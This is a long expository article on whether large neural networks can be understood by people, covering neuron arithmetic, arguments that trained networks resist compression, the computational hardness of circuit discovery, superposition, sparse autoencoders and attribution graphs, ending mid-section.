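# Whether large neural networks can be understood by people, and when statistical or geometric summaries are enough to control them

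## What it means to understand or control a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play Go at superhuman level and, as large language models, run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The engineers who build a large network can read every number inside it but cannot fully explain how it arrives at its answers. Researchers disagree about whether anyone ever will, and about whether people need such an explanation to control these systems.

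### Neurons, weights and training

The basic part is the neuron, a unit that takes in several numbers and puts out one. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, work through a neuron with three inputs. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, which fixes how much that input counts, then adds up the products and one further number, the bias. With inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is

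0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.87.

The neuron then passes this sum through a fixed curve, here the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The result, 0.70, is the neuron's activation for this input. A different input would give a different activation, but the weights and bias would stay the same. Weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, though researchers often call all of them "weights".

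Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as its inputs. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Three neurons in two layers can compute it. In Jurafsky and Martin's solution, the first neuron in the middle layer adds the two inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1, and gives 0 if the result is negative. The output neuron subtracts twice the second activation from the first. If both inputs are 1, the middle activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. If only one input is 1, the middle activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. This network has nine parameters, and a person can hold all of it in mind. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, the second is active only when both are on, and the output neuron uses the second to cancel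 the count.

The parameters of a large network are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from random values and uses a loss, a number that measures the error between the network's outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The University of Washington's *Neural Networks* lecture slides give the rule as w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose the right answer for the three-input neuron was 1, the loss is half the squared gap between the output and the right answer, and the learning rate is 1. One step moves the weights to about 0.23, 0.34 and 0.91 and the bias to 0.56. The output rises from 0.705 to 0.725, and the loss falls from 0.044 to 0.038. Training a large network takes an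 enormous number of such steps.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens so far. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, August draft). Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the network again produces writing. These models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

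### Complexity, not secrecy

Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network, even though people often call networks black boxes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a trained network: its architecture (how the neurons connect), its data, its task (the loss that training should reduce) and its learning rule. All of these are explicit, and researchers can record every weight, activation and loss value during training. Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because the ingredients interact through a very large number of parameters at once, and because the data are hard to describe simply.

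Researchers can also change any of these numbers and watch what happens. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and explains why it has not been enough. Some models contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. In others, when researchers switch off one part, different parts take over its function, so a part that seems idle in an experiment may only have a substitute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken the researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Such a physicist could still be unable to explain the larger things those atoms form.

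Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many of the leading systems keep the weights and training data secret, so outsiders can study only the systems' behaviour. If the companies published the weights, outsiders would still face the same problem of understanding the network that the companies already have.

### Recipe, mechanism and aggregate regularities

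"Understanding a network" can mean at least three different things, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

One way to understand a neural network is to understand its recipe: the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students learn to read such code, and can then vary the recipe and apply it to new problems. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They also think the recipe is more useful than the trained weights, because someone given a trained image classifier without knowing how it learned could do little with it beyond its original task.

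Understanding a network's mechanism means knowing the procedure that the trained network itself carries out. Mechanistic interpretability looks for this procedure by finding features (properties the network represents internally) and circuits (connected components that together do an identifiable part of the computation). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism, following the philosophy of science, as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. A purely descriptive model only records a regularity, while an account of the mechanism also identifies the parts responsible and so indicates where to intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own activations. A table with four rows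 reproduces every output of the exclusive-or network but does not explain its middle layer. Williams and colleagues add that a network need not have one correct division into parts, since the best division for controlling it may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

Aggregate regularities are patterns in quantities that summarise many weights, activations or examples at once. The standard comparison is with a gas, whose temperature and pressure allow accurate prediction and control without anyone tracking its molecules. Training has similar regularities. As Jurafsky and Martin report, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow roughly as the square root of the computing budget. Four times the computation therefore calls for about twice the parameters and twice the training tokens, a calculation that uses no information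 about individual neurons. How far the comparison with gases extends is disputed. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it applies to brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and retain traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and retain traces of a whole lifetime. Trained weights seem more like brain cells in this respect.

### Levels of study

Simon and colleagues compare ways of studying deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics, their name for a theory that describes the training process in aggregate terms, would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They expect that people will need all three, with mechanistic interpretability connecting the other two.

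The scheme resembles an older one from cognitive science. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which one can study any information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how a physical medium carries out those steps. For a cash register, the computational level is arithmetic, the algorithmic level is a procedure for adding digits and carrying, and the implementation level is gears or chips. The obvious pairing matches psychology with the computational level, biology with the algorithmic level, and physics with the implementation level.

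The levels fit neural networks only loosely, and authors place the same work at different levels. Ku and colleagues put circuits at the implementation level, together with single neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that this level covers only the matrix multiplications and the hardware, about which people already know nearly everything, and that explanations of mechanism belong higher up. Authors also differ on which system the levels describe. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply them to the learning process, so for a network that learns to act from rewards, the "algorithm" is the training algorithm. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this leaves open what algorithm the trained network performs. If two researchers both claim to have explained a network's algorithm, one may therefore mean how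 it was trained and the other how the trained network works.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling

The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine that a person can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. Explanation, prediction and control are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the others. A gardener who gets a better crop by moving her pots to a sunnier wall has some control, though she cannot explain the plant or predict how many tomatoes it will produce. Her neighbour, who has twenty years of notes, can predict the first ripe fruit to within a week but cannot explain the date or bring it forward. A botanist looking at a dead crop can explain that blight spread in the wet weather, but he could not have predicted the outbreak and cannot undo it.

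McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues describe, predicted from the training objective alone that a language model would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fit this prediction when they tested it on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The training objective explains these errors at Marr's computational level, but this explanation does not identify a circuit or provide a way to correct them.

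In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with prediction in the scientific sense, a claim about what the model will do. If the claim turns out to be false, that counts against the explanation behind it.

People can also control a network without being able to explain it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses Sutter and colleagues' theorem that, for any suitable algorithm, one can in principle construct a translation that lets people manipulate a network in that algorithm's terms. If so many algorithms qualify, successfully manipulating the network this way is weak evidence about which of them explains it. According to the paper, a good explanation is valuable because it accurately predicts what the system will do in new circumstances.

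Better predictions of how interventions will affect a neural network need not lead to better control of it. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests on the small language model GPT-2 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, separately scores how well a method predicts the effects of candidate interventions and how good the resulting choice is. Suppose two edits have true effects of 10 and 9, and the larger effect is better. A method that estimates them as 9.4 and 9.6 is nearly right about both but picks the worse edit because it ranks them in the wrong order. Estimates of 20 and 5 would be much less accurate but would lead to the better choice.

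### Usable control

The gardener's control is too weak a standard for a system on which people depend. Control of a network is usable when it passes four tests:

1. There is a setting that people can change, such as a training choice, a weight or an activation.
2. They can predict, before they change it, what it will do to a stated target.
3. They have measured what else it does.
4. The results hold on new cases, ones that played no part in choosing the setting.

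The three-input neuron passes all of these tests. Anyone can calculate that raising its bias from 0.5 to 1 will increase its output for the original inputs from 0.70 to 0.80. The change also raises the output when all inputs are zero, from 0.62 to 0.73, which is a fault if the neuron should stay low there. Because the sigmoid always increases, a higher bias will raise the output for every possible input. People seldom have such a guarantee for a network with billions of parameters and must rely on measurement.

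Explanations, like settings, need to be tested on new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation* gives the example of a translation system that may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender or may use gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, so repeating the experiments cannot decide between them. Only unfamiliar inputs for which the two explanations predict different behaviour can show which one justifies an intervention.

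### Four positions

Researchers hold four broad positions on understanding and controlling large networks. Some, including Lillicrap and Kording, suspect that a trained network holds too much irregular detail about the world to compress into anything a person could grasp. Others, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and try to recover them part by part. Simon and colleagues look for laws of training that govern aggregate quantities rather than individual weights. A fourth group works with the geometry of a network's activations, in which a property such as honesty may correspond to a direction that people can read or alter without tracing any circuit.

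## The case that trained networks exceed human comprehension

Lillicrap and Kording use an argument about compression to question whether people can understand trained networks. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from the size of modern models, the limits of human minds, and the mathematics of searching a network for its working parts.

### The compressibility argument

The argument starts from Lillicrap and Kording's premise that a person needs a compact description of a system to understand it. They base this on experience so far. People, or some other intelligent beings, may yet find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

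Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody had a comparable set of rules for Go when Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better. They judge that writers of instructional books, who have long tried to distil the game, have largely failed.

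By one estimate, there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable Go games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Advice that rules out half of these games leaves 5 × 10^1599. A thousand independent pieces of advice, each ruling out half of the remaining games, would still leave about 10^1299.

The number of possible games does not by itself show that Go is beyond human comprehension. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With large enough piles, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet one rule gives perfect play: write the pile sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of 1s in every column. The argument about Go therefore rests on the long record of failed attempts to summarise it, which is good evidence that a summary is hard to find but weaker evidence that none exists.

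The next premise is that most of a network's knowledge comes from the world, which is full of facts that can't be derived from general principles. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, so even one kilobyte of facts about each would come to 30 megabytes, about as much text as thirty long novels. A system that matches people across many subjects has to store a similar amount of detail, so it should be harder to compress than a program that only plays Go.

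Attempts to compress trained networks give some support to the view that they exceed human comprehension. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people cannot understand the compressed versions either. Even small networks that recognize handwritten digits are hard to convert into a form a person can follow.

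They conclude that people can understand the recipe for a network but perhaps not the trained result. They allow that someone may one day invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they propose a demanding test for it. People would have to be able to use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, with no training. They also suggest that researchers look for a proof that this is impossible.

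The ImageNet figure supports Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion less than it first appears to. At two bytes each, 100,000 parameters take up 200 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. People fail to understand such a network mainly because they cannot translate the numbers into anything meaningful, rather than because there are too many of them. The balloon premise also has a gap, since someone can understand how a telephone directory works without knowing any of the numbers in it. If a network's procedures can be separated from its stored facts, people could learn the procedures and treat the facts as data. The pessimistic conclusion depends on facts and procedures being thoroughly mixed together, which Lillicrap and Kording assert more than they show.

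### Terabytes against a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, engineers could probably have built something far smaller instead.

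A person who read one weight every second, without sleeping, would take about 31,700 years to read a model with a trillion weights, so nobody will understand such a model by reading it. But a large object can still have a short description. The multiplication table for the numbers from one to a million also has a trillion entries, and anyone who can multiply can work out any of them. A language model is surely less regular than a multiplication table, but we can't tell how much less from its size alone.

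Hendrycks quotes a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This is a good objection to an explanation meant to replace the model, but a weaker one to an explanation of one thing the model does, because that doesn't require being able to reproduce the whole model.

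Hendrycks's point about edge cases is harder to answer. He argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary of the main features leaves those situations out, and they are often where the risks arise. Suppose a summary correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's answers, and the model answers ten million questions a day. The summary will be wrong about 10,000 answers a day, and its users will not know which. Hendrycks also cites New York University professor Bob Rehder, who warns that people seeking explanations tend to look for general patterns and may overlook the exceptions. Hendrycks only has to show that short explanations omit the cases people most need to know about, not that networks have no explanation.

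The argument from tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, is weaker. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, and Hendrycks thinks it ambitious to expect a clear account of the reasoning in models of similar complexity. But the drivers are relying on introspection, whereas researchers study a network from outside, with a record of every activation. People cannot introspect on the reflex that keeps their eyes steady while the head turns either, yet Lillicrap and Kording cite it as an example of something simple enough for scientists to model well. Hendrycks also points to the disappointing record of research on circuits and sparse autoencoders, and prefers to study patterns across many neurons.

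### Unexplainable and incomprehensible

Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the stronger claim that some decisions of a sufficiently advanced AI will be beyond human understanding in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He treats unexplainability as a problem for the AI sending the explanation and incomprehensibility as a problem for the person receiving it. The definitions overlap more than this suggests, because a decision that is incomprehensible to every human is also unexplainable to humans.

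His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. An applicant would learn nothing useful from a report of all hundred facts and every weight. A report of only the two most important facts would be understandable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Rewriting the network as an enormous tree of "if" statements would not help, because people could read each statement but could not understand the whole.

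Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that the problem is general. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same holds at any length, so some strings are incompressible, and he infers that some decisions are too. The theorem is sound, but it concerns all possible strings, most of which look random. Training does not choose weights at random, so a given network may or may not be among the incompressible cases. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem, that some true statements about numbers have no proof, by pairing decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs. This argument has a similar weakness, since the pairing, as he concedes, need not preserve what the decisions are about.

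Yampolskiy aims these arguments mostly at superintelligent systems, and accepts that people can understand simple programs in restricted domains. The rest of his case is about human limits, such as short-term memory, which holds about seven items. He also argues that nobody could understand an idea that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. One of his own examples suggests that people could still understand a lot about a superintelligent system's decisions. A superintelligent chess program could show that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could check this and learn why the sacrifice is correct without knowing anything about how the program found it.

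The phrase "any human" also sets the limit at what one person can know, and researchers in a field often know more than that collectively. The proof in algebra that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Dividing the work would also cut the time needed to read a trillion weights to a little over three years, if 10,000 people each read one weight a second.

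However, the weights affect one another, and a trillion weights form about 5 × 10^23 pairs. Examining one pair a second each, the same 10,000 people would need more than a trillion years. Mathematicians can divide a long proof because it consists of lemmas, and someone who uses a lemma needs to know only its statement. A field could understand a large network in the same way if the network could be divided into parts that people could study separately and summarise briefly. If it cannot be divided this way, adding researchers will help very little.

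### Short answers to particular questions

People rarely need to know everything about a network. In a simplified version of Yampolskiy's mortgage example, a model adds up points for a hundred facts about an applicant and approves any total above zero. One applicant's income and savings contribute 30 points, and each of the other 98 facts can add or subtract at most 0.2. Those 98 facts can subtract at most 19.6 points in total, so income and savings were enough for approval regardless of the rest of the application. This explanation mentions only two of the hundred facts, but it is a completely accurate answer to the question of what was enough to get the loan approved.

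*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online forum post, argues that understanding a subject partly means being able to give a short answer to a specific question without going through everything you know about the subject. Another forum member, Jake Mendel, had asked why, if understanding is compression, nobody understands a network after putting its weights in a ZIP file. The post answers that a ZIP file is useless until someone unpacks it.

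The post compares this ability to a locally decodable code, which lets a reader recover any bit of a message from a few positions in the encoded version, even if part of it is damaged. If the reader may look at only two positions, the length of the encoded version grows exponentially with the length of the message. The post suggests that understanding may involve a similar trade-off between brevity and quick access.

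That comparison is too pessimistic, because the extra length is there to protect against damage. An encyclopedia with an index gives quick access to any entry without growing exponentially. One commenter also asked why the parts of an explanation should match the parts of the original file. Four numbers in a weight matrix may look arbitrary until someone notices that they describe a rotation, which a single angle specifies.

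If short answers are possible, Lillicrap and Kording's first premise is too strong, because a person needs a compact answer, not a compact description of the whole network. But finding the small part of the network that supplies the answer may require searching all of it. Some questions are also about every possible input, such as whether a mortgage model would ever reject an applicant because of their postcode. Computer scientists have studied both difficulties precisely.

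### How hard it is to find a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats the search for circuits as a set of mathematical problems. It covers multilayer perceptrons, networks of layered neurons like those in the exclusive-or example, which also form part of the transformers behind modern language models. One basic problem is to determine whether a given network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input, meaning a group of neurons that produces the same output when all the others are switched off.

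A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit on one input by switching off the other neurons, running the network and comparing the outputs. Finding the circuit is much harder. A network of 300 neurons has about 10^90 possible groups of neurons. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube, which is 27 million for 300 neurons.

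NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Almost all experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results depend on this belief, as the same researchers, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, acknowledge in an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024).

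That earlier paper shows that finding small sufficient circuits is NP-hard by turning a known hard problem into a network. Suppose there are six friendships among five people, and we want to know whether any three of them are all friends. The proof turns this question into a network of 13 neurons: one for each person, one for each friendship, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exactly when three such friends exist. The same construction works for any number of people, so a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find groups of mutual friends, which is NP-hard. The researchers conclude that questions about a network can be hard to answer even with full access to it and the freedom to change any part.

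The problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. In the exclusive-or network, switching off the middle neuron that detects when both inputs are 1 makes the output wrong in that case but leaves it correct in the other three. A researcher who tested only those three cases would believe that the smaller circuit explained the network. This network has only four possible combinations of inputs, so anyone can test them all, but a network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10^30. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local questions, about particular inputs, and global questions, about all inputs, partly explains why circuits that look faithful in experiments often fail on new data.

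Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one as close to the smallest in proportion as the user likes. This does not by itself exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of fast method that allow for chance or occasional failure. The problem stays hard when the network has few layers. Finding a few inputs that settle a decision, like income and savings in the mortgage example, is hard even with only one layer between input and output.

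Other questions about circuits turn out to be easy. These are the results for a single input or a known set of inputs:

| Problem | What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-hard; the smallest is also hard to approximate |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard; the smallest is also hard to approximate |
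| Patching | At most k neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make other inputs give the same output | NP-hard; the smallest is also hard to approximate |
| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard; the smallest is also hard to approximate |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general; manageable if the group is small |
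| Concept neurons | At least k neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Fast |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it cannot do without | Fast |

The quasi-minimal circuit is the most useful of the easy cases. The full network reproduces its own output, and a network with no neurons does not, so if a researcher removes neurons one at a time, the output must break at some step. The researcher can find such a step by testing the halfway point, keeping the half that contains the break, and repeating, which takes about ten tests for a network of 1,000 neurons. The result is a working circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and removing the identified neuron from the full network may have no effect, because other parts of the network may do the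 same job.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of a popular automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The method tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how a search that removes components one at a time can get stuck. In a simplified version, one component carries the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the cancelling components alone spoils the output, so the search keeps all three, even though removing both would leave the single component that was needed.

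### Trained networks and the worst case

An NP-hardness proof establishes that no fast method works for every network, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. It does not directly establish how hard the networks that engineers train are to analyse. The proof's 13-neuron network encodes a puzzle about friendships, and a network that learned to recognise road signs may have a structure that is much easier to analyse. Many problems that are hard in the worst case have good practical solvers. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers can translate the search for a sufficient circuit on one input into a standard logic problem, for which such solvers exist. This translation does not work for circuits that must match the network on every input.

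*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) shows that, under its definition and certain assumptions, reverse engineering is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The paper nevertheless finds standard computing systems that people can reverse-engineer.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. The methods may instead perform badly because they are crude, in which case better ones could succeed on the same networks.

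Hadad and colleagues tested a stricter method for finding circuits in small image-recognition networks. Ordinary methods check a circuit on a sample of inputs. The new method joins the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses verification software to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary method took 0.23 seconds on average, and its circuits passed this stricter test 46.5% of the time. The new method took about 50 minutes, and its circuits always passed, with about 19 components instead of 16. On TaxiNet, another image dataset, the ordinary circuits passed only 9.5% of the time, and the new method took three minutes.

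In some runs the researchers calculated a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit and found a circuit of exactly that size, the smallest possible. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, but they could do it because these networks were small. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor reason to give up on a particular network. Circuits checked only on samples still deserve distrust, because the ordinary circuits had low pass rates.

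It is uncertain how far this success extends. The guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect it to keep improving. Faster software alone is unlikely to produce a guarantee about everything a large language model might do. Researchers would probably also have to find some regular structure in the trained network that shortens the search.

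## The case that networks can be understood part by part

Mechanistic interpretability assumes that trained networks have this kind of regular structure. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues set out its working assumptions in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of an image-recognition network. They proposed that a network is made of features, such as a wheel or a window, and circuits that connect them, such as one that detects a car from its wheels and windows. They also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If they are right, researchers could study a large network part by part and use what they learn to help them understand other networks.

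Understanding a network part by part requires finding the right parts. Researchers started with neurons, then mostly switched to features that a second network extracts. In late 2026, some went back to neurons.

### Labelling neurons

Researchers label a neuron by running many inputs through the network, collecting those that activate the neuron most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, too many to label by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activation marked beside each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activation on other passages from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how closely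 these predictions matched the real activations. About 5,200 neurons (1.7%) had descriptions that scored above 0.7, which means the description accounts for roughly half or more of the variation in the neuron's activation.

A label can also look convincing and be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, using sentences from several collections of text. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme in another, partly because each collection covers only a small part of the sentences people can write. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label.

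### Superposition

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call neurons with a single meaning monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Google's 2014 image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons.

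Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. In one version, the two activations are coordinates on a sheet of paper, and each concept is an arrow of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. To test for a concept, we measure how far the activations extend along its arrow. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a cut-off of 0.5 picks out "dog" alone. If "dog" and "heart", two places apart, are both present, each reads only 0.19, while "apple", which lies between them, reads 0.62. The test then wrongly detects "apple" and misses the two concepts that are present.

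Superposition works only if few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. If at most three of 10,000 features are active at a time, about 167 billion patterns are possible. If the network has 1,000 neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

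*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, which remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with capacity to spare, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Nobody has measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

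Most early tests used toy networks whose features the experimenters had chosen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which trains a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 neurons that learned from ordinary text and has few neurons active at once. The smaller layer's squared error was about 8% of the normalising scale, so a narrow layer can closely imitate a much wider sparse one. Superposition requires this kind of compression, though whether ordinary networks learn it on their own is a separate question.

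Training can also push neurons towards single meanings. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that when data fall into clusters, a substantial fraction of a network's neurons specialise in one cluster each, and many of these neurons stay mostly inactive on the other clusters. This happens without cluster labels or a built-in mechanism for sorting the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers must first separate the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It takes a list of activations x and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. From f it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original activations:

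f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the standard version, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. The researcher chooses λ, the size of the penalty.

Lowering one term often raises the other. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction that uses two features, with strengths 2 and 1, and leaves a squared error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. A perfect reconstruction that needs ten features with a total strength of 6 has a loss of 0.6. Training therefore favours the first, which is less accurate but uses fewer features.

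In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, and scored the features as far more interpretable than the neurons, whose median score was 0 out of 14.

A readable list of features can leave out much of what the model does. Researchers test this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that one such replacement usually made a model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacements in several layers, which may add further damage.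 He also pointed out that raw loss figures make the problem look small, because an autoencoder could miss half of the features, or even 90% of them, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but said that converting loss into computation accurately is hard. Bushnaq's estimate is for autoencoders from 2024, and later ones may do better.

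The features also turned out to be less definite than they looked. A later article in Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams obtained different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Finding a readable feature doesn't confirm superposition either, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, these methods can find readable features where there is no superposition. By 2025 many researchers had given up hope of a single technique that would explain everything.

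### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer on a single prompt, which a list of features does not explain. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, made of sparse features like those of an autoencoder. They then add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that the output for that prompt is exactly the same. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the researchers draw the largest contributions as arrows in an attribution graph.

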